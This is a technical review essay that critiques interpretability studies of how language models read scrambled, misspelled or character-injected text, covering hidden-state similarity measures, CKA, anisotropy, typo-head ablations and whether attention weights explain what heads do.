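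The gap between the levels is better evidence than the scores themselves, because the words, sentences and layers are the same at each level. The models evidently preserve less of a word when its letters are more scrambled. Surprisingly, the scores hardly changed when Wei and colleagues replaced all the surrounding words with underscores. This may be partly because the target words were so long. Very few English words share the twelve letters of "relationship", so context has little to add. It might help more with a short word like "robe", which has the same letters as "bore".

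In the two smaller models, the score for heavily scrambled words kept rising through the last layer. In the 70B model, it levelled off and then declined in the last layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models reinterpret such words as unrelated ones instead of forcing them to align with the originals. But larger models are generally more accurate on scrambled text. In the tests by Zhuo and colleagues, accuracy with every word shuffled was 0.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, 14.0% for Qwen3-8B and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B. The late decline could instead come from next-token prediction, since a model may have recognised the word and still predict different text after a garbled spelling than after a correct one.

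To validate the score, Wei and colleagues compared pairs of scrambling levels for the same word. They checked whether the level with the lower final-layer score also moved the model's predictions further from those for the original word. The share of pairs that fit this pattern rose with the difference in scrambling and approached 100% at the maximum difference.

Much of that rise comes from the design of the test. One of the five levels is zero scrambling, where the score is 1 and the change in predictions is 0 by definition, so almost any pair that includes this level will fit. The last column of the table shows the result expected if the score were unrelated to the predictions in the remaining pairs, so that half of them fitted by chance.

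| Difference in scrambling | Possible pairs of levels | Pairs that fit automatically | Expected share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The real shares may well be higher at the smaller differences, but the upward trend alone doesn't validate the score. The test also covers only the final layer, from which the model computes its predictions directly, so it can't validate the score in the middle layers, where one would look for evidence that the model rebuilds the word.

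### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states at once. Let A be a matrix with one row for each token of the clean text, and B the matching matrix for the corrupted text. After subtracting the mean from every column,

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each text, make a table of the dot products between every pair of tokens. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is high when the tokens are related to one another in the same way in both texts, even if every hidden state has changed.

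For example, if corruption reversed the sign of every vector, cosine similarity would be −1 and CKA would be 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models trained on clean data with models trained on noisy data, notes that CKA ignores any rotation of the hidden states, and also reports cosine similarity. If corrupted text rotated all the hidden states in the same way, CKA would still be 1, but the next layer might be unable to use them because its weights are fixed.

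In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare six kinds of corruption in GPT-2, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They sampled 300 Wikipedia passages and kept the first 128 tokens of each. Similarity generally fell as the corruption rate rose. It was lowest for random character substitutions and typos, and stayed comparatively high for shuffling, which reordered whole tokens within a stretch of text.

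CKA pairs the rows of two matrices in order, so both must have the same number of rows. Shuffling or replacing whole tokens keeps the number of tokens the same, but changing characters doesn't. Chan and colleagues warn that truncation in such cases "restores equal matrix size but not semantic token correspondence".

The effect can be large even at low rates. If 5% of characters change, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of being damaged, so the first damaged word usually comes within the first five or so. Once a damaged word splits into an extra token, every later row is paired with the wrong clean token. After ten extra tokens, row 60 of the corrupted matrix corresponds to row 50 of the clean one. CKA could then be low even if the model read every word perfectly, so part of the ranking may be an artefact of this misalignment. Ranking by GPT-2's average prediction loss, where higher is worse,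 gives a different order. At a rate of 30%, the loss was 7.2 with character substitutions and 8.6 with token substitutions.

Truncation would not work for injected text, because the first 128 tokens under 1-Inj cover only 64 characters, or roughly 16 clean tokens. Using one row per word would fix this. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) did this for translation models, pairing each ungrammatical word with its corrected form before computing CKA. For injected selectors, pairing word ends would also give one row per word.

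CKA and cosine similarity are not very sensitive to small differences. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that when the hidden states change slightly, the largest effects on the numerator and denominator of CKA cancel. The remaining effect depends on the square of the change, so a change half as large lowers CKA by only a quarter as much. Cosine similarity behaves the same way. Adding a perpendicular component 10% as long as the original vector lowers the similarity only from 1 to 0.995. If the difference between "two bolts" and "three bolts" takes up a small part of the hidden state, either measure could miss it, even though it changes the answer.

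### Unrelated words are already similar

The most serious problem with these similarities is the lack of a baseline. Random vectors have a cosine near zero, but hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh documented it in 2019 in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), it persisted across their layers.

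In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured how strong the effect is in 21 newer models. They drew 5,000 random pairs of hidden states from sentences in ten languages and averaged their cosine similarities. At the layer where the languages overlapped most in each model, the average was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and at least 0.86 in the others.

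Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has three numbers. The first is large for every clean word, and the other two identify the word. One word is (10, 1, 0) and another is (10, 0, 1). The identifying numbers have a cosine of 0, but the full states have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. Now suppose that corruption changes the first word to (1, 1, 0). The identifying numbers are intact, yet the state's cosine with its clean version is only 0.77. Here, the correctly recovered word is less similar by cosine to its clean version than an unrelated word is.

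Holmström and colleagues did not test Qwen3-30B, the model in which Zhuo and colleagues found similarities above 0.6. If its baseline resembles that of Qwen3-8B, a corrupted word with a similarity of 0.6 is less similar to its clean version than two random words of ordinary text are to each other. The model could still have read the word, as the example shows, so the similarity would be very weak evidence of whether it had.

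As in the example, a few dimensions of real hidden states are much larger or more variable than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel called these "rogue dimensions" in 2021. In Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions out of 4,096 accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer they examined. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the language of a sentence from its hidden state. In the middle layers of several models, including the Qwen3 family, the classifier was no better than chance when it used only the dominant directions, but 96 to 99% accurate when it used all the others. Word identity could also be encoded in directions that barely affect a raw similarity.

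Some of the extreme values occur at particular tokens. The first token of a prompt often has a few very large entries in its hidden state, known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of such a token points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traced massive activations in Qwen3-30B itself and linked them to the tokens that many heads focus on.

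Massive activations can ruin a comparison that averages hidden states over positions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test in which almost any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. A single token near the start dominated the average, so the researchers had to exclude the first position. Comparing only the hidden states at the ends of words avoids this problem if the word isn't the first token.

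The baseline also changes from layer to layer. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine between randomly chosen words jumps in the second layer and then falls. Some of the rise and fall in a Semantic Reconstruction Score could therefore come from these baseline changes. The gap between light and heavy scrambling at the same layer is less affected by them.

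### Which comparisons would help

The simplest control is to compare each corrupted word with the wrong clean words as well as the right one. If s is the average similarity to the right word and b is the average similarity to the wrong ones, then

adjusted similarity = (s − b) / (1 − b)

gives 0 for no preference and 1 for a perfect match. A similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the baseline is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the baseline is 0.5. One could also rank all the clean words by similarity and count how often the right one comes first. In a problem with 50 different words, chance would be 2%.

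Wrong words taken from elsewhere in the problem differ from the right word in position and context, so a model might match the right word for those reasons alone. A stricter test would replace "bolts" with "balls" in the clean sentence and check which version the hidden state of the corrupted "bolts" resembles more. Replacing "two" with "three" would test whether the hidden state preserves the numbers, which determine the answer to a maths problem.

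Researchers should also subtract the average hidden state before taking cosines, as *Kronecker Embeddings* does, and report results with and without the dominant dimensions. Chan and colleagues removed the five dimensions with the highest variance. However, some of the dimensions removed this way may carry information that the model uses. For corrupted text, subtracting separate averages for the clean and corrupted runs would be sensible, since the selectors may shift all the hidden states in the same direction.

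Character-level tokenisation reduces Qwen3-30B's accuracy very little, so comparing its hidden states on spelled-out and normally tokenised text would show how far they can move with almost no loss of understanding. If that similarity were also about 0.6, a similarity of 0.6 under injection would be no cause for concern. Text made of random letters and selectors would show how much similarity comes from the format alone.

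One could test the argument from length by corrupting only the last ten words of a problem and putting increasing amounts of clean text before them. If similarity still fell, accumulated misreadings could not be the reason. Corrupting the earlier text while keeping its length fixed would show how much those misreadings contribute. Adding neutral filler to the clean version, so that each word ends at the same position in both texts, would help separate the effects of position and noise. Each test would need many problems to average out the effect of word choice.

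Finally, if similarity measures understanding, it should predict success. One could test this by comparing the adjusted similarity on problems that Qwen3-30B solves and fails under 1-Inj, matching the two groups for length and difficulty in clean form. Key words and numbers should have separate scores, because a misread quantity usually harms the answer, unlike a misread name.

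## What do other attention measures find in misspelled and scrambled text?

The clean-character score works only when the corruption inserts characters that a head could ignore. Scrambling inserts none, so researchers who study scrambled words and typos have measured attention in other ways. Wang and colleagues, in *Word Form Matters*, measured how much attention stays inside a scrambled word, and found heads that focus on the word's pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, measured how evenly heads spread their attention, and found that the heads that react most to a typo spread theirs more widely. The two studies measured different things and used different controls, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

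### Attention inside a scrambled word

Wang and colleagues used the same three Llama models and 7,556 passages as for their Semantic Reconstruction Score. A scrambled word usually breaks into several tokens, and only the last of these can draw on all the others. They therefore added up the attention that the last token gives to every token of the word, including itself:

AttentionSelf = sum of weight(last token, t) over every token t of the word

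Each head's score lies between 0 and 1. To compare layers, they also summed the scores of all heads in each layer.

AttentionSelf rose with the amount of scrambling in every layer of all three models, and was by far the lowest for unscrambled words. In the two smaller models it rose and fell repeatedly through the layers, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic pattern. The 70B model did the same in its first half, then stayed low for many layers before rising sharply at the end.

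Wang and colleagues then looked for individual heads with high scores, which they call form-sensitive heads. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads each. In its last layer, heads 14, 24 and 25 scored high for unscrambled words and at every level of scrambling. In the first layer, heads 2 and 3 scored high only when the word was scrambled. Heads 12 and 26 in the middle layers seemed to produce the cyclic pattern. As scrambling increased, more heads became active, and those already active stayed active. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have specialised heads for processing the form of a word, and that these heads are more active when the form is more damaged.

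### Scrambled words have more tokens

A simpler explanation for much of this is that AttentionSelf can rise just because it sums over more tokens. The target words are single tokens until they are scrambled, so AttentionSelf covers one token for "relationship" but might cover four for "relatinioshp".

The table shows the scores of heads that attend by position alone and know nothing about spelling.

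| Where the head attends | Word of 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tokens back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three tokens back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly over 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These heads reproduce most of the findings. The head in the first row scores high at every level of scrambling, as do heads 14, 24 and 25 in the last layer. Those three must attend to their own position when the word is a single token, because AttentionSelf then includes nothing else. The head in the second row scores high only for scrambled words, as do heads 2 and 3 in the first layer. As the number of tokens grows, more heads score high, and those that already did continue to. The number of tokens probably grows with each level of scrambling, because heavier scrambling leaves fewer familiar fragments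 for the tokeniser to keep whole.

Heads that attend to the token a fixed distance back are common, and Cheng and colleagues found them in Llama3-8B, a close relative of the models here. It is not known whether the named heads in Llama-3.2-1B are of this type. One could test this by splitting the correctly spelled "relationship" into as many tokens as "relatinioshp" and comparing each head's scores on the two. A head that responds to scrambling would score higher on the scrambled version, while a head that attends by position would score the same on both.

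A head that attends by position might still help the model read the word. Joining fragments requires some head to carry information from one to the next, and a head that always attends to the previous token does that. Yang and colleagues found that blocking attention within words in the early layers reduces both word recovery and accuracy, so this attention matters on spelled-out text. But AttentionSelf can't show that a head specialises in damaged words, or that the model devotes more processing to them.

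### Does the model need context?

Wang and colleagues also claim that word form matters far more than context. Their reconstruction scores barely changed when they replaced surrounding words with underscores, apart from a slight drop when they replaced all of them. In the 3B model, AttentionSelf followed the same pattern with no context. They say human readers, by contrast, turn to context when a word's form isn't enough.

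The attention result is weak evidence for the claim, because attention would be stable whether or not the model had been using the context. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the scrambled word and 60% to the text before it. If that text is replaced with a row of underscores, the head can keep the same split, even though the 60% now brings in nothing useful.

The reconstruction scores are better evidence, because removing the context should lower them if the model depends on it. However, they don't measure the effect of later context, because the hidden state at the end of a scrambled word can't reflect anything that comes after it. A model that hasn't identified a word by that point could still identify it a few words later, and a score taken at the word itself would miss this.

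The choice of words also matters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how often scrambling makes English words indistinguishable. They sorted the letters of each word in the British National Corpus alphabetically, either leaving the first and last letters in place, which makes "form" and "from" identical, or sorting all of them, which also makes "listen" and "silent" identical. Out of about 1.1 million distinct words, only 1,372 became identical to another word when the outer letters stayed in place, and 13,904 when all the letters were sorted.

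However, many of these words are very common. Multiplying the counts by the words' average frequencies gives about 2.5 million occurrences in the first case and 36 million in the second, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. The letters alone therefore identify about 97% of the words in running text if the outer letters stay in place, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but only about 64% if the outer letters move too. Long words are ambiguous even less often, so Wang and colleagues' test was unlikely to show an effect of context.

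When a scrambled word's letters could spell more than one word, context usually shows which one is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word from BERT, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, and checked which candidate it rated most likely. BERT chose the right one 96.6% of the time when the outer letters stayed in place and 97.0% when they didn't. Some of this success may come from word frequency, because always choosing "with" over "whit" would rarely be wrong. The rest of the sentence was also clean, so the test measures how much an intact context helps and is weaker evidence about text in which every word is damaged.

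*Close or Cloze* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) reports a finding that fits both results. In the open models tested, success at recovering damaged words without context correlated with success in context and affected how well the models classified hateful and toxic text. Reading the word itself therefore seems to be a large part of the skill, even if context helps with the remaining cases.

### Rotary position embedding as an explanation

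In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo and colleagues instead credit rotary position embedding (RoPE) for models' ability to cope with shuffled letters. Letters that change places within a word stay close together, so RoPE rotates their queries and keys by similar angles. Zhuo and colleagues think, though they did not test it, that this lets attention treat the letters as a single set, from which the model can reassemble the word without working out their order.

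RoPE might be necessary for reading shuffled words, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models that all use some form of it get very different results. With every word shuffled, Qwen3-0.6B solved 0.8% of the maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B solved 35.8% and DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4%.

It is also unclear whether RoPE makes it hard for a head to distinguish the positions of nearby letters. The slowly rotated parts of the query and key barely distinguish neighbouring tokens, but the quickly rotated parts can separate them sharply, which is how some heads attend to exactly the previous token. A model could therefore use RoPE to ignore the order of letters or to track it precisely.

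A model that treated the letters as a set would also have to rely heavily on context, because Zhuo and colleagues shuffled all the letters of a word, including the first and last, which makes many more words ambiguous. The tokeniser also often splits a shuffled word into fragments of several letters. "Apepl" might become "ap", "e" and "pl", so the model would first have to know which letters each fragment contains. One could test the explanation directly by changing RoPE's position numbers without changing the text. If closeness matters, placing the fragments of each shuffled word further apart should make the word harder to read.

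### Heads that react to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for heads that fix typos in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept the 5,000 definitions (1,000 for Llama) that it answered correctly with the most confidence. Accuracy on clean text was therefore 100%, and any errors came from the typos.

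Each typo was a random letter or digit inserted into the word that mattered most for the answer. For example, "a young swan" could become "a youneg swan". The experiments used either one such typo or 16.

A typo also changes the number of tokens. For example, "young" is one token, but "youneg" is two, "you" and "neg". Unlike Wang and colleagues, Tsuji and colleagues controlled for this. For each definition with a typo, they made a correctly spelled version with the same number of tokens, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". If a head behaves differently on "you, neg" and "y, oung", the number of tokens can't be the reason.

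Their score measures how far a head's attention is from an even spread. At position i, a head can attend to i tokens, and its focus is

focus(i) = [sum of weight(i, j) · log₂(i · weight(i, j)) over every j up to i] / log₂ i

The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the head's attention and a perfectly even spread. Dividing by log₂ i, its largest possible value, puts the result between 0 and 1. With four tokens, an even spread scores 0, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.32, and putting everything on one token scores 1. Tsuji and colleagues added up the focus over all positions in the prompt, averaged over prompts to get a score s for each head, and then computed

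Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

where "split" is the control with extra tokens. A positive Δ means that the head concentrates its attention more when there is a typo, and a negative Δ means that it spreads its attention more widely. They call the heads with the largest Δ in either direction typo heads. They also searched the MLPs for "typo neurons" with a similar comparison.

In every model, the most negative Δ was about ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive one. The average Δ was between −0.003 and −0.005 with one typo and about seven times as large with 16. Nearly the same heads topped the ranking in both cases. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads fix typos by considering the wider context rather than by focusing on specific tokens.

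### Why Δ tends to be negative

Subtracting the higher of two controls can make Δ negative even when typos have no effect beyond breaking up words. Suppose a head's average focus is 0.60 on clean text and 0.50 on both the split text and the text with a typo. Breaking up the word accounts for the whole drop, but Δ is −0.10. If breaking up the word had instead raised the focus from 0.40 to 0.50, Δ would correctly be 0. The formula therefore removes the effect of extra tokens only when they increase focus.

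Chance would also make Δ negative more often than positive. If the three scores differed only by random noise, the typo score would be the highest a third of the time, and Δ would be negative the other two thirds. Noise alone wouldn't rank the same heads at the top with both one typo and 16, but an effect of the extra tokens would.

The size of this bias depends on whether the calculation sums or averages over positions. The printed formula sums, and the split text has at least one more position than the clean text, so the split text's total would almost always be higher and Δ would be a fair comparison between typos and splits. If Tsuji and colleagues averaged instead, the bias could be considerable. Reporting s(typo) − s(split) by itself would avoid the problem.

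Wider attention also doesn't necessarily mean that a head is using more of the context. Most typo heads, like many others, attend strongly to the first token of the prompt. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first of 20 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. If a typo reduces the 0.8 to 0.7, the focus drops from 0.64 to 0.49. The head attends much more widely on this measure, but it may only be attending less to a token that contains no information about the definition.

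### What happens without the typo heads

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Tsuji and colleagues also intervened on the models. They used 100 definitions to identify typo heads. They then switched off the top 1.5% of heads by setting all their attention weights to zero, and measured accuracy on the remaining definitions. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the results for Gemma 2, in percent.

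| Model | Heads switched off | Clean text | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100 | 86 |
| | 3 random heads | 87 | 80 |
| | 3 typo heads | 81 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100 | 93 |
| | 10 random heads | 80 | 76 |
| | 10 typo heads | 89 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100 | 95 |
| | 22 random heads | 35 | 33 |
| | 22 typo heads | 69 | 67 |

Losing the typo heads harmed the 2B model more than losing random heads did, but it harmed the 9B and 27B models less. In their February 2025 preprint, Tsuji and colleagues concluded that typo heads are less important than other heads in larger models. In the version published that November, they concluded that many heads work together to fix typos in larger models, while a few specific heads do it in small ones.

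Neither reading follows from the table. If a head fixes typos, switching it off should hurt performance mainly on text with typos, widening the gap between the last two columns. Switching off the typo heads narrowed the gap from 14 points to 6 in the 2B model and from 5 to 2 in the 27B model. It widened the gap only in the 9B model, from 7 points to 8. Switching off the heads mostly hurt the models' general ability to name a word from its definition, with or without a typo. Tsuji and colleagues themselves suggest that typo heads may process context in general.

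The comparison with random heads is also weak because Tsuji and colleagues ran every experiment only once. The accuracy figures are precise, since they come from thousands of definitions, but they depend heavily on which heads were drawn. In the 2B model, the random group had three heads, and a different three might have lowered accuracy by two points or by thirty. Repeating the draw many times would show whether 81% is unusually low.

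Results for the other families vary even more. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off random heads left accuracy on clean text at 97%, while switching off the typo heads reduced it to 46%. In the Llama models and the two larger Qwen models, switching off either set reduced it to 18% or less, so these tests can't show anything about typos. With ten random heads switched off, Llama-3.2-3B produced strings such as "bridge" followed by "and" over and over. This happened with many different random draws, so it was probably not due to the loss of one essential head. The researchers suggest that these models depend on most of their heads working at once, but can't explain why Gemma 2 is less affected.

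The most important limitation, which Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method "cannot distinguish" heads that help to fix typos from heads that typos have damaged. A head's attention may change because it is repairing a word or because the misspelled word has disrupted it, and Δ is the same in both cases. Their example is head 11 in layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, which marks sentence boundaries and changes when there is a typo. The preprint describes this head as damaged, and the published version adds that it may also detect typos.

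### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the two studies with the clean-character map.

| | Clean-character map | Wang and colleagues | Tsuji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Three selectors after every character | Scrambled inner letters in one long word | A letter or digit inserted into key words |
| Measure | Attention to ASCII characters | Attention from a word's last token to the whole word | Distance from evenly spread attention |
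| Control | None | The same word as a single token | Clean text, and clean text with as many tokens |
| Finding | Some heads attend mostly to clean characters | Attention within the word rises with scrambling | The most distinctive heads attend more widely |
| Intervention on the model | None | None | Switching heads off |

The studies disagree about focus largely because they use different controls. A head that joins the pieces of a word will join "you" and "neg" in the misspelled version and "y" and "oung" in the correctly spelled one. It scores high on both, so its Δ is close to zero and it doesn't count as a typo head. Wang and colleagues compared scrambled words with single tokens, so they picked up the heads that this control removes. Both results can be true of the same model, because some heads may join fragments regardless of spelling while others spread their attention when a word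 looks wrong.

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to the first half of this. It ranks heads by their effect on a model's prediction loss for text with typos, and a first-layer head that merges word pieces had the largest effect. The ranking is rough, as the post points out, because the loss covers the whole text and depends on much besides reading the misspelled words.

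The clean-character map is also compatible with wide attention, because a head can ignore the selectors and still spread its attention over many characters. In a 960-token problem with three selectors after each character, a head that attended evenly to all 240 characters and to no selectors would have a clean-attention score of 1. Its focus on the scale of Tsuji and colleagues would be only 0.20, because its attention would be spread over so many tokens.

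The two studies gave their models tasks that need different amounts of context. Wang and colleagues tested whether the hidden state of a long scrambled word that keeps all its letters resembles that of the original, and the letters are nearly always enough for that. Tsuji and colleagues tested whether a model can name a word from its definition, which requires reading several words together even when there are no typos. Heads that attend widely are bound to matter for this task, which would explain why removing them hurts performance on clean text too.

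In this task, a model can read a typo correctly and still answer wrongly. Given "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge" where the dictionary has "gruel". It had evidently recognized the misspelled word, but the answer counts as damage from the typo. A model could also ignore "porzridge" and guess "gruel" from "oatmeal".

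## Does a head's attention pattern show what the head does?

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what it does with that information. A head can give nearly all its attention to clean characters and still add almost nothing to the hidden state, and two heads with the same pattern can have opposite effects. When Chan and colleagues restored the heads of GPT-2 one at a time in corrupted text, a score for what each head writes to the hidden state predicted the head's effect far better than scores for where it attends.

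### Attending and writing are separate steps

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divide each head into two parts. The query-key part computes the attention weights. The output-value part determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. If x(j) is the hidden state at position j, the head's output at position i is

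output(i) = sum of weight(i, j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O over every position j up to i

The matrix W_V turns the hidden state into a value vector, and W_O turns that into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Neither matrix is used to compute the head's attention weights. If you set W_O to zero, the head's attention map for a given prompt would stay the same, but the head would add nothing to the residual stream.

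Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two parts can be studied separately. They imagine running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has a single attention layer and no MLPs, its scores for the next token in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Attending to a particular token changes each vocabulary entry's score by a fixed amount multiplied by the attention weight. Researchers can calculate those fixed amounts from the model's matrices without running it on any text.

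In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, which make a token more likely to come next when they attend to it. Some of them seemed to specialise in words that the tokeniser splits. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but is otherwise split into "R" and "alph". At an "R", these heads attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". The attention pattern shows only the link from "R" to "Ralph", so the output-value part is needed to see that the head is completing the word.

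### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to clean characters and 0.2 to noise, so its clean-attention score is 0.8. If the clean characters' value vectors have length 0.1 after multiplication by W_O, they contribute at most 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the length of the head's output. If the noise vectors have length 2, the noise can contribute 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, five times as much. This head would be one of the darker cells on a map of attention weights, even though most of its output can come from the noise.

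Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product directly:

value-weighted attention(i, j) = weight(i, j) · |v(j)|

Here v(j) is the value vector after multiplication by W_O, and |v(j)| is its length. They applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average. In the head with the widest relative spread, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The twentyfold difference in the example is therefore extreme for BERT, but smaller differences could easily change the ranking of heads with similar scores.

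They also found that rarer words had longer value vectors in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and vector length. Rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Variation selectors are much rarer than letters in ordinary text. If the same pattern holds in Qwen3-14B, the model that Zhuo and colleagues mapped, the selectors may have longer vectors than the letters, and the map would then overstate how much the letters contribute. This is a large extrapolation from BERT, but it would be easy to check, because any program that records attention weights can also record value vectors.

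Length is still not the whole story, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction:

contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) · |v(j)| · cos(v(j), o(i)) / |o(i)|

where o(i) is the head's output. The contributions to each output sum to 1, like attention weights, but a token that pushes against the output has a negative contribution. The table applies the three measures to the example above, assuming that all the clean vectors point one way and all the noise vectors another.

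| Measure | Clean characters | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 80% | 20% |
| Value-weighted attention, as a share | 17% | 83% |
| Contribution, if clean and noise vectors are at right angles | 4% | 96% |
| Contribution, if they point in opposite directions | −25% | 125% |

Cunningham and Cirone tested which measure best identifies the tokens that matter, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B. They ranked the tokens in each text by each measure, zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a measure is good, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should make prediction much worse, and zeroing the lowest-ranked should have little effect. Raw attention did worst, value-weighted attention did better, and contribution did best, for every model and at every removal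 rate. One of the two datasets was uncorrupted GSM8K.

They also calculated how much of the variation in contribution each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45%, attention and length together 58%, and attention and direction together 83%. Since attention is part of the definition of contribution, these figures are not evidence of whether contribution is the right measure, and the removal tests are a better guide to that. The figures do show that attention weights are a poor substitute for contributions.

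### Attention sinks

The first token of a prompt often attracts most of a head's attention, whatever the token is. It is an example of an attention sink. BERT's sinks include [SEP], a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] receives a lot of attention but contributes little, because its value vectors are short where its attention weights are high. The rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69. Full stops and commas showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.25). The map of Qwen3-14B counts these punctuation marks as clean characters, so some of the attention to clean characters could be going to tokens that contribute very little.

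The usual explanation for sinks is that the attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to has to put its attention somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the arithmetic for diffusion language models, which generate text differently, but the same arithmetic applies here. A head's output can't be longer than the attention-weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and the rest on vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.145, so the head is nearly switched off.

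Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks are more active than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in similar directions (their average cosine is about 0.2), while the first token's vector points slightly against them (about −0.2). The first token can therefore cancel some of what the head picks up from other tokens. Suppose its vector has length 0.5, the rest of the text gives a combined vector of length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output has length 0.5 when all the attention goes to the first token, but only 0.41 when 76% does, because the two vectors partly cancel.

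To test whether this matters, they shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. The model's predictions got steadily worse. So even a head's attention to a sink can affect the output, but it does so by damping the head's output rather than passing on information about the first token.

### Heads that suppress the token they attend to

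A head that attends to a token can also make the model less likely to produce it, which researchers call copy suppression. Copying and copy suppression differ only in the output-value part of the head. Suppose the vector u represents the letter e in the hidden state, and multiplying by W_V and W_O turns u into λu. With an attention weight of 0.8 on the e, the head adds 0.8λu to the residual stream. For the same attention map, the head adds 0.4u if λ is 0.5, which makes the e more prominent, and −0.4u if λ is −0.5, which makes it less prominent.

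Numbers like λ are the eigenvalues of the combined matrix, and Elhage and colleagues used their signs to identify copying heads. They also saw hints of the opposite in some heads, which had large negative eigenvalues and attended mainly to the current token. They raise the possibility that such heads delete information from the residual stream to make room for something else.

In corrupted text, a head that removes noise in this way might have a very low clean-attention score, so its cell on the map would be nearly white. At a selector, it could attend to the selector itself and subtract its vector, leaving whatever earlier heads had written there about the letters. A dark cell could belong to a head that deletes the separate letters, either because the model has already combined them into a word or because the head is doing damage. Nobody could distinguish these cases using only the attention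 weights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights can explain before models like GPT-3 existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied much simpler networks. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, which reads a text once in each direction and produces a hidden state for every word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of those states, which the network uses to make a decision, such as whether a film review is positive. People often take the weights to show which words were responsible for the decision.

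Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. For IMDb film reviews, the average correlation with attention was about 0.37 for the gradient and 0.30 for deletion, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65.

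They then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste", but different weights that favored words such as "was" gave the same prediction. It seems odd to say that "waste" explains the decision if attending to "was" would have led to the same one.

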